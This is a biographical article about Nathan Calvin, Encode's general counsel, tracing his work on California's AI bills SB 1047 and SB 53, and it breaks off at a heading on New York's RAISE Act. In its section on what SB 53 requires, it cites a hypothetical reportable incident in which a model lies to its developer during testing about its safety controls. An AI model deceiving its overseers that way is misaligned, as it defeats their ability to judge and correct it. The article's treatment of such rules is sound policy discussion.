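# Nathan Calvin: career in law and AI policy

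## Who is Nathan Calvin, and how did Calvin come to AI policy?

Nathan Calvin is an American lawyer who works on laws for the most capable AI systems. He is general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that pushes for AI safety legislation in Congress and state legislatures. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, while in high school, and it was called Encode Justice until at least 2024. Before joining Encode, Calvin worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties and liability that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. At Encode he worked on SB 53, the California transparency law that Newsom signed a year later. He has also led the group's scrutiny of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. OpenAI subpoenaed him during that dispute, as Zershaaneh Qureshi has recounted.

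A general counsel is an organisation's chief lawyer, responsible for its legal position and strategy, including what it files in court and how it responds to a subpoena. Calvin's job has also included policy work. In July 2026 Encode listed him as both general counsel and vice president of state affairs, in charge of "legal strategy and state policy initiatives". In late August its team listing still gave both titles, but his profile page, Encode's *Nathan Calvin*, gave only general counsel. That omission is weak evidence that he had left the state post, so it is safest to say that he is general counsel and held the state post at least into the summer of 2026.

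Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a technical research organisation. Unlike a general counsel, who handles an organisation's own legal affairs, a policy counsel is a lawyer who works on legislation. The job involves drafting and amending bills, considering how a court would read them, and arguing for them to legislators and their staff.

The Action Fund was a sponsor of SB 1047. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps to draft and pass it. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author, though in Congress that person is called the sponsor. In an August 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Calvin said that State Senator Scott Wiener published a bill setting out only his intentions, then looked for organisations that could help turn it into detailed legislation.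 Wiener's office approached the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. Calvin therefore worked alongside Encode before he joined it.

A "frontier model" is usually one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field use the term loosely, but a law has to define what it covers. The August 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost at least $100 million. The largest models with public estimates at the time, including GPT-4, had taken about 10²⁵, so the bill would have covered the next generation of models but no existing ones. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the threshold was arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, and accepted that it would miss some dangerous models. A law covering any model that seemed dangerous overall would leave developers unsure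 whether it applied to them.

### Timeline

| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Co-president of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence & Law Society |
| 2022 | Graduates from Stanford Law School with a JD |
| No date on record | Master's in public policy, Stanford |
| No date on record | A summer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| Around 2022–23 | A year in the US Senate; in Senator Alex Padilla's office in January 2023 |
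| 2023 | Fellow of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, Johns Hopkins |
| By August 2024 | Senior policy counsel, Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| By September 2025 | At Encode, working on SB 53 |
| April 2026 | Speaks on Encode's policy work at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center |
| July 2026 | General counsel and vice president of state affairs, Encode |

The two rows that begin with "by" give the latest possible start dates. Encode's biographies don't give the dates when Calvin joined Encode or the Action Fund. He was still at the Action Fund when he recorded the podcast interview on 19 August 2024, so he moved to Encode within the following thirteen months.

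### Stanford and the ACLU

Stanford Law School (2022) listed "Nathan Z. Calvin" among that year's recipients of the JD, the standard American law degree. He was one of 22 JD graduates in his class to receive the school's highest pro bono distinction, for at least 300 hours of unpaid legal work. There is no record of whom he did that work for. Every recent biography, including the one the Berkman Klein Center published for the Harvard event, lists his master's in public policy without a year.

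Calvin and a fellow student, Jesse Shulman, ran the Artificial Intelligence & Law Society in the 2021–22 academic year. This is the earliest firm evidence of Calvin's interest in AI. The academic year ended months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before a surge in public attention brought many other lawyers to the subject.

Calvin may have been working on AI policy by February 2020, when the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a working paper by a Nathan Calvin and Jade Leung. In *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, Calvin and Leung (2020) asked why the big AI developers were collecting patents while giving away so much of their research and software. They argued that a company holds patents mainly so that it can threaten a countersuit if a rival sues, and publishes its work to attract researchers and draw customers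 to its paid services. The centre's annual report described this Nathan Calvin as an affiliate (GovAI, 2020). The only evidence that he is the same person is the shared name and field, and neither Encode nor Harvard mentions the paper in its biographies of Calvin, so it doesn't belong in the timeline without better evidence.

The only record of Calvin's summer at the ACLU, which litigates and lobbies for civil liberties, is his own mention of it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Asked which opponents of SB 1047 he respected, he named Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who defends open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). As Calvin described Howard's view, releasing a model amounts to publishing a very long list of numbers, and government should never be able to stop someone from doing that. Calvin said that his summer at the ACLU had left him with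 respect for hard lines of this kind, and that anyone who wants to restrict something useful should have to meet a very high bar.

He did not accept the conclusion. He argued that if the list of numbers can break into the electric grid and shut it down, calling it a list of numbers settles very little, just as calling plutonium a combination of molecules would. They disagree about whether a rule against restricting publication can have exceptions. By Calvin's account, Howard does not dispute that models could cause serious harm, but denies that this gives the state the right to stop their release. Calvin thinks a large enough harm can outweigh the rule. The exchange shows how he reasons about limits on government power, but not what he did at the ACLU, when, or in which office.

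### The Senate year and the biosecurity fellowship

Two accounts of Calvin's year in the Senate appear to differ. Encode wrote in a longer version of *Nathan Calvin*, from November 2025, that he had spent a year on the Senate Judiciary Committee as a technology policy fellow. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023), listed him in the office of Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat.

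The two descriptions are compatible. Padilla sat on the Judiciary Committee, and a senator on a committee needs people in his own office to read its bills and prepare him for its hearings. A fellow who did that work for Padilla could fairly use either description. This is the most likely reading, but neither source confirms it, and Calvin could also have moved between the office and the committee's staff during the year. Neither source identifies the fellowship programme or its funder, which matters because outside programmes pay many of the fellows who work in Congress. There is also no public account of the bills or hearings Calvin worked on.

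On 12 January 2023, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced that Calvin, then working in the Senate, had been chosen for a different fellowship, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. It was a part-time training programme, not a research post, for people whose jobs touch on epidemics or the misuse of biology. The Center chose 31 fellows from more than 227 applicants, and Calvin's class included staff of the World Health Organization, NATO and the White House science office. Over the year the fellows were to attend three workshops of several days each, along with networking events. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that also funds work on AI safety, supported the programme.

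The student society shows that Calvin was interested in AI before the fellowship began, so the order of his jobs does not establish that biosecurity led him to AI. He listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first when 80,000 Hours asked what dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, but he did not mention the fellowship in that interview.

### Calvin's stated reasons

Calvin has explained why he thinks the work matters, but there is no published account of how he first came across AI safety, who persuaded him, or what other careers he considered.

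In an interview with 80,000 Hours, after criticizing AI companies that ask for regulation and then oppose it, Calvin said he worked in AI policy partly because he found AI "extremely cool and interesting and amazing". He counted some AI systems among the most remarkable things people have made.

He then called safety a "collective action problem", in which each party acts sensibly for itself but the combined result is bad for everyone. A developer that spends time and money on making its models safe risks falling behind competitors that release products quickly to earn as much as possible. Calvin argued that companies left to themselves will therefore choose speed, so government has to require care of all of them. This argument holds even if no one in the industry is reckless. Calvin credited Anthropic with taking the risks seriously and engaging with the text of SB 1047, but still expected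 it to feel the same pressures as any other large company.

Many people inside the companies would answer that they understand the technology far better than officials do and should make these judgements themselves. Calvin said he could see how someone arrives at that view, and that it leads somewhere "really dysfunctional". He has good grounds for his claim about the incentive, since companies facing a collective action problem will do too little when left alone. But that does not show that a legislature will pick the right remedy, and most of the fight over SB 1047 was about the remedy.

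His other main reason was timing. Compute for training was growing so fast, he told 80,000 Hours, that a government waiting for unmistakable proof of danger would start building its rules too late. If a catastrophe came first, the law that followed would probably be harsher and cruder than anything then proposed. He made the same argument two years later in *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?*, a mid-2026 interview with MTS. There he compared an unregulated AI industry to nuclear power before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, one accident away from a public that will tolerate almost no risk. Cars have brakes and seatbelts, he said, "so that you can drive fast". He had fairly light measures in mind, such as transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. He also said he was grateful for critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, who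 ask how officials might abuse a new power.

This argument is addressed to people who want AI to succeed, and Calvin presents himself as one of them. He has not said whether it is what first brought him into the field.

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that he works on state law because, in his experience, there was far more opportunity to move policy in the states. He had spent a year in the Senate and would much prefer federal rules, and he would be glad to see Congress replace a law like SB 1047 with a uniform national standard. But he did not expect that to happen soon, since Congress had been promising a data privacy law for years and had not passed one.

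He also thought that states underrate their power. His example was Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small cages, wherever the farm is. Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court let the measure stand. Calvin concluded that a state can set terms for products sold within its borders even when the producer is elsewhere, as long as it does not favour local firms. Since AI companies want to sell one product everywhere, a rule in one big market can change what they build for all of them. On this view, California's leverage came more from its consumers than from the AI laboratories based there, and New York, Texas or Florida could do much the same. But he noted that the pork decision was close, that a small state that asks too much may lose the product, and that California's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work in the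 state.

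## What did Calvin do at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund?

At the Action Fund, Calvin helped write SB 1047 and defended it in public. Almost everything on record about his time there concerns that bill. The organisation was new when he arrived. It formed in July 2023 and had two employees that year, according to Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits. As a 501(c)(4), it can lobby far more freely than its research affiliate, the Center for AI Safety, which is a charity. The Action Fund calls itself nonpartisan, and its current priorities are mostly national, such as chip manufacturing and the security of computing power.

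Calvin's start date at the Fund has not been published, but the Fund did not exist before July 2023, and he was its senior policy counsel by February 2024. That month, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener quoted him in support of the new bill in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the bill took shape

Wiener seems to have started work on AI legislation without the Fund. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, a statement of intentions that could not become law in that form. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office's announcement, described a framework with most of the later bill's parts. Developers of the largest models would test them for dangers, tell the state how they planned to respond, and face liability for foreseeable harm. Cloud companies would check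 the identity of very large customers, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small firms. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, but the announcement did not mention the Action Fund.

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors came in after that and put "additional technical meat on the bones". He said Wiener stayed deep in the details and wanted to agree with the approach himself, unlike legislators who leave such things to staff. Encode, Calvin's present employer, credits him with having "spearheaded collaboration" with Wiener and Encode, which describes coordinating as much as drafting. No public document attributes a particular clause to him.

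Others at the two affiliated organisations also worked on policy. Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who runs the Center for AI Safety, spoke for SB 1047 alongside Calvin. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, guessed that Hendrycks's group had supplied technical expertise and that Hendrycks had helped win Elon Musk's endorsement. Nick Beckstead says in *About Me* that he was the Center's policy lead before founding another group, but he gives no dates. Encode brought in young activists and, late in the fight, more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

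The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, cared most about CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten credits the group with inventing the idea, but CalCompute was already in Wiener's framework in September 2023. Either the group was talking to Wiener before the other sponsors joined, or the blog is wrong about who invented CalCompute.

The bill's text changed a great deal between spring and late summer. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the March draft, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the June draft.

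| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Late August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models |
| Main standard | Certify, under penalty of perjury, that dangerous capabilities can reasonably be excluded, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
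| State body | New Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board, with no new division |
| Compulsory outside audits | None | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Calvin said Wiener added the $100 million floor partly in response to complaints about startups. The AI company Anthropic, which was then neutral and offered its support in return for amendments, doubted that California could run a competent new regulator. Calvin thought its concerns about money and technical staff were fair, and the state's budget deficit was another reason for doubt.

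The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 (Economic Security California Action, 2024), and the Assembly passed it on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported the Assembly vote that evening as 41 to 9, while Astral Codex Ten later gave 49 to 15, probably because Assembly members can add their votes after the first count. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by a smaller margin, 29 to 9, even though the bill had become milder. Earlier that month, Calvin had noticed that opposition was growing even as the bill was softened. He thought opponents were reacting less to the text than to the prospect of other states copying it, and that they wanted to "slam the door shut" on rules for models as such.

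After the last vote, Calvin said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill. That slightly overstated the support. In a poll reported by Astral Codex Ten, with wording agreed on by supporters and opponents, 62% were in favour and 25% against.

### What the August version required

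*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as the California Legislature passed it, covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If those prices were $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, training a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost $150 million, and the bill would cover it. If prices halved over the next year, training an identical model would cost $75 million, and the bill would not cover it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

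Now suppose a startup fine-tunes the first company's model, meaning it trains the model further on new data. If the startup uses 10²⁴ operations at a cost of $1 million, it takes on no duties as a developer. If it uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of $40 million, it becomes the developer of a new covered model, because it meets both thresholds for fine-tuning (at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million).

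Supporters said that the original company would stay responsible for cheaper changes. The final wording was unclear on this, because its definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies fine-tuned with less computing only if the work cost more than $10 million. But the original company still had to plan for "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, so the drafters probably intended the supporters' reading.

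Calvin expected the first models covered by SB 1047 to appear in 2025, and outside estimates put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ operations from that year. Descriptions of SB 1047 as a law for models that don't exist yet are therefore out of date.

Before training a model, a developer had to guard it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", including harm from altered versions of the model. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and follow the protocol. Before release, it had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. The bill let developers choose their own tests and precautions, which made it flexible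 but meant they could not be sure in advance that they had done enough.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of similar severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

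Only the state's Attorney General could sue under these provisions. The Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. This was broader than the summary by 80,000 Hours, which described the liability as applying when a developer broke the rules and critical harm followed. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for the $150 million model. A court could also award damages and order a company to change its practices.

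Employees could report violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not punish them for it. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It also covered warnings about a dangerous model when nobody had broken any law, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

### Voluntary promises and reasonable care

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047 mostly wrote into law safety commitments that large developers had already made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. These included commitments on testing for serious risks and on cybersecurity. He suspected that companies that ask for regulation often want the state to let them certify their own compliance and to impose their current practices on everyone else.

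The Assembly committee agreed that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. But a ban on releasing a model, enforced by an outside auditor and the Attorney General, goes much further than a promise to test it. Calvin himself wavered on how far the bill went. In the same answer, he called it "remarkably modest" and ranked it with the European Union's AI Act as a step forward.

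His main legal argument was based on reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. Under that standard, a person or company that causes foreseeable harm by failing to take sensible precautions may have to pay for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California's civil code already applied this rule to everyone. Calvin argued that AI companies mistakenly believed software was exempt. He thought they were generalising from Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. The disclaimer in an open-source licence would not protect them either, because it binds only the people who accept the licence, and a stranger harmed by the model has not accepted it.

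Calvin argued that even if the duty already existed, the bill would help by stating it in a statute, so that companies wouldn't have to infer it from old court cases. He said only that there was a "very real argument" for liability under existing law. If a criminal misused a model, its developer could argue that the criminal caused the harm, and nobody could be sure how a court would rule.

SB 1047 would have settled part of that question by covering harm that a model "materially enabled". It also listed factors for a court to weigh, such as the quality of the company's safety plan and how it compared with those of its peers, so the bill did more than restate the law. Calvin's description also fits only the final text, since the March draft asked developers to certify that they could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities, which is far more than negligence law requires. According to Kohler's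 *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), some advocates thought the move to reasonable care had weakened the bill.

### Startups and the cost of compliance

Opponents warned that the bill would crush startups, and some wrongly said that it would send founders to prison. The perjury clause in earlier drafts applied only to deliberate lies by developers of very large models, and the final version had no criminal penalties. Calvin said that a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can afford to test it.

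He took more seriously the worry that large developers would become less willing to share their models with the small companies that build on them. A $100 million threshold would not help a startup if the developer it relied on stopped releasing models.

He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or about $1.5 million to $13.5 million for the $150 million model. He based this on conversations with people who knew the work, and he gave no breakdown. The estimate is plausible for testing and audits, but it seems to leave out the cost of delaying or cancelling a release, which could be far larger. The top of his range is close to the maximum fine for a first violation. The fine alone would have given a careless company little reason to comply, so the main incentive had to come from the threat of damages and court orders.

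Calvin liked liability because it adapts to uncertainty. If a company tests for a danger and the danger never appears, it owes nothing. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that this made the bill sound free if the risks weren't real. She was right, since every covered developer would have had to pay for plans and audits either way. Calvin then made a better argument, that people insure their houses without being certain of a fire. By that argument the cost is worth paying, but only if his estimate of the risk is roughly correct.

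### Open-weight models

The bill held open and closed models to the same standard of care. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that its shutdown rule would deter people from building on open models, since someone might have to switch them off. Calvin said this was false, and the final text supports him because it required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. The June draft was less clear because it applied the words "controlled by a developer" to altered copies but not to the original model.

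The harder problem was strangers modifying a model. Calvin imagined a future version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, that could easily find ways to break into critical infrastructure. In his scenario, Meta trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes it, then someone removes the refusals for a trivial sum and causes a catastrophe. He did not think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility for something so foreseeable. He acknowledged that closed models also have weak safeguards, but their developers can at least cut off a user.

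This example doesn't answer Jeremy Howard's objection, which does not depend on how dangerous a model is. For anyone who accepts exceptions, the important question is how many releases the bill would have blocked. Calvin thought it would have blocked very few, only those where the model cost more than $100 million, tests showed that it could cause a catastrophe, and the developer had no way to release it safely. That is a fair reading, but nobody knew what precautions a court would consider reasonable for a release that can't be recalled, and a cautious company might have kept a safer model closed as well.

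Some opponents also said the bill would help China. Calvin saw a tension in this argument, because several of them wanted the most powerful American models to be open to everyone, including China.

### Thresholds and the case for federal law

Calvin made his largest concession on the thresholds. If someone could build a very dangerous model for $10,000, SB 1047 would not cover it. He doubted that any state law could, because a model that cheap would spread regardless of California's liability rules. The bill was a bet that danger would come from large, expensive systems and that training would get cheaper gradually. He agreed that the bill would not do much if a breakthrough made training 10,000 times cheaper. He also granted that people had worried before GPT-4's release about dangers it turned out not to pose.

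The other main objection was that the federal government should handle this. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, pointed to federal work already under way, and OpenAI argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security. The bill would have given way to federal law wherever the two conflicted. Calvin preferred federal rules too, but he would not rely on President Biden's executive order on AI, because a new president or a court could undo it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, five months after the interview.

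Calvin also used his argument from market size to answer the threat that companies would leave California. SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving its head office would not exempt a company unless it also gave up its Californian customers. He admitted that firms had held products back from Europe because of its rules, and that they would do the same in California if the cost of complying were high enough, but he thought this bill's costs were far below that level. That is hard to dispute if his cost estimate was even roughly right. But the argument shows only that California could make companies comply, which does not answer Pelosi's complaint that the state should not be the one to try.

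### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it would impose strict rules on large systems even for trivial tasks, without considering whether they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Still, he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act.

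Calvin had already conceded the weakness on small models that Newsom raised six weeks later. Calvin's answer was that the law should aim where it could have an effect. Newsom did not address that argument in his message or explain how a state could control cheap models. His point about use makes sense for an AI system that screens job applicants or reads medical records. It makes less sense for the harms in SB 1047, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon might get it from a general chatbot that is not deployed in a high-risk setting.

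Supporters suspected other motives. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources on the losing side, pointed to lobbying by Ron Conway, an investor and major donor to Newsom. The lobbying may have contributed, but the blog had no direct evidence that it was decisive.

Calvin responded publicly in a short statement in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety", because catastrophic threats might arrive quickly, and said that the movement behind the bill was "just getting started". He did not address Newsom's reasons one by one. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while there was still time to amend the bill.

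In August, Calvin had already acknowledged that SB 1047 might fail. He told 80,000 Hours that bills often fail several times before they pass and that campaigning builds political strength, though he admitted that his opponents had been building theirs too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the successor law, SB 53, as narrower than SB 1047.

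## What has Calvin done on state AI law at Encode?

At Encode, Calvin has worked mainly on SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener wrote after the veto. He joined the group between August 2024, when he was still at the Action Fund, and 18 March 2025, when a press release from Encode (2025) quoted him as general counsel and vice president of state affairs. Both groups had sponsored SB 1047.

Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Revanur was not one of them because she was still in college. By August 2026, Encode's team page listed ten people, most of them in Washington.

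### The state affairs post

In this post, Calvin is responsible for Encode's work on state bills. He has commented to the press on draft bills, appeared at hearings in Sacramento, and explained the enacted laws to reporters and students.

He shares this work with several colleagues. Adam Billen, now co-executive director, worked on both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Sunny Gandhi, the other co-executive director, has concentrated on federal law. Seve Christian runs Encode's California advocacy from Sacramento and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53 before joining the group. Calvin is based in Washington, so by 2026 he was probably setting the direction across states and leaving the daily work in Sacramento to Christian, though Encode does not say this explicitly.

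Calvin is general counsel and probably still holds the state post too, although his August 2026 profile omits it. Encode's announcement of a talk he gave in April 2026 gives both titles in the text but only "General Counsel" in the note about the author. The most likely explanation is that Encode uses a shorter biography in some places.

### How SB 53 grew

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he set up a working group to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, was one of its three leaders. While the group deliberated, Wiener moved SB 53 through the Senate with only two parts of the old bill, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. Encode co-sponsored it with Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

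Calvin called the working group's March 2025 draft report "a great starting point" and said Californians deserved to know how the largest companies were handling serious risks. Encode's press release also praised the draft's support for outside audits.

The final report came out in June, and in July Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53. Encode (2025) quoted Calvin as saying that the bill "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies". He had made the same argument for SB 1047, but it suits SB 53 better, because the new bill mostly required companies to publish safety plans and keep to them. Anthropic raised the same collective action problem as Calvin when it supported the bill. It wrote to the Assembly's privacy committee that, without such a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

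### The hearings of July 2025

CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks the California legislature, lists Calvin as appearing on SB 53 at Assembly hearings on 1 and 16 July.

The first was before the Judiciary Committee. According to *Senate advances SB 53 and SJR 1 addressing AI risks* (2025), a machine-written summary with a disclaimer that it may contain mistakes, representatives of Encode and the Economic Security Project praised the whistleblower protections, arguing that employees could expose a danger before it became a serious threat. The summary does not name Encode's speaker, who was presumably Calvin.

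The argument addresses a gap in the law. California already protected employees who reported legal violations, but a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. The working group gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. An employee who reported such a release might have had no protection.

At the second hearing, before the privacy committee, Calvin stood in line with the other supporters and said that Encode was a co-sponsor and supported the bill, but he made no argument for it. The committee allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Wiener's witnesses were Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and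 Consumer Protection* (2025).

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 53, objected that the bill singled out large developers, though a small company could build on an existing model and end up with something just as risky. Newsom had made much the same point when he vetoed SB 1047. Opponents of that bill had complained that it burdened startups, so supporters now faced criticism for sparing them. Daylami also attacked a new requirement for outside audits, arguing that nobody understands the technology better than its developers. Auditors would need technical help for that reason, but it is a poor argument for letting companies check themselves.

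Robert Boykin of TechNet, a trade association, worried that the bill would cover harmless small tools only because a large developer had made them. He also thought incident reporting might be better coordinated nationally. In a joint letter reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the industry groups compared disclosing the required cybersecurity details to a bank publishing the locations of its security cameras.

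The committee passed the bill 10 to 0. Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, supported this one but told Wiener to spend the next two months settling his differences with the opposition.

### What changed before the signing

Wiener largely did so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a further hearing on 11 September.

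| | As the committee passed it in July | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller companies above the computing threshold | Outside the transparency rules | A short report on each model, and incident reports |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
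| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |

The industry groups got much of what they had asked for. The July text required companies to describe their precautions "in specific detail", while the final text requires them to describe how they "approach" each subject, which largely meets the complaint about security cameras. Wiener also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. In July the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counted by itself, but in the final version it counts only if it results in death or injury. This is a serious loss, because warning the state about a stolen model is most useful before anyone has used it.

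One change made the bill broader. The July version defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final version lowered the number of people to 50.

The biggest loss for Encode was the audits it had praised in March. Billen, not Calvin, testified for the group on 11 September. According to the CalMatters transcript, Billen said the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and others. Calvin later told Goldman that he had kept quiet about a dispute with OpenAI while "we were trying to get it through", so he was evidently involved in the campaign then. Public documents do not show which terms he negotiated.

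The Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Harvard Law School's *AI Policy at the Frontier* (2026) calls Calvin "a central figure behind" the law. Calvin's *Harvard Berkman Klein Center*, Encode's page for the event, uses the same words, so the description is probably Encode's and not an outside judgement. It is plausible, given his post and his public role in the campaign, but Encode's team page also credits Billen with helping to advance SB 53.

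### What the law requires

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, what it does about those risks, and how it guards unreleased models against theft. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

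Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. An incident can be reportable even if no one is hurt. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the example of a model that lies to its developer during routine testing about how well its safety controls are working. The developer must report the lie if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

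SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 has neither requirement and creates no new liability for harm. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nobody has been hurt. But a company can legally skip the test if its framework says it uses no outside experts.

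Companies' freedom to weaken their frameworks limits Calvin's argument about voluntary commitments. A company may do so whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Competitors can therefore still race to lower their standards, though they have to do it in public. The penalty is also a weak deterrent, at no more than 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. The law has to depend mostly on employees, journalists and customers reading the documents and objecting.

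The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services must start sending the legislature anonymised summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027. The state's technology department must report by the same date on whether the law's definitions still fit the models companies are building. CalCompute cannot begin until the legislature funds it.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office while the bill was being negotiated. According to Goldman, the company asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Calvin objected that this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from the law's main requirements.

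OpenAI had a reasonable case. A company that already documents its tests for the federal government and the EU does little for safety by documenting them again for a state, and might better use that time for more testing. Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

Calvin's objection holds on this point because the two arrangements differ in what they make public. According to Wiener's office, companies give their safety plans to a European regulator in private, while SB 53 makes them publish a less detailed version. A developer excused from SB 53 because it had joined the European code could have kept its plans from the Californian public, even though publication was the bill's main purpose.

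The final law handles duplication with a narrower exemption than OpenAI proposed. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal rules or guidance instead, but only if these are at least as strict and are meant to address catastrophic risk. Under OpenAI's proposal, signing an agreement would have been enough. Encode co-sponsored the bill that contained the narrower exemption, so it objected to OpenAI's terms rather than to the principle of an exemption.

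Calvin waited until October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, to make his complaint. He told Goldman that he had not wanted the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI when the bill's merits mattered more. He also said he was reacting to a post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. By then OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin's private communications about it.

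### New York's RAISE Act

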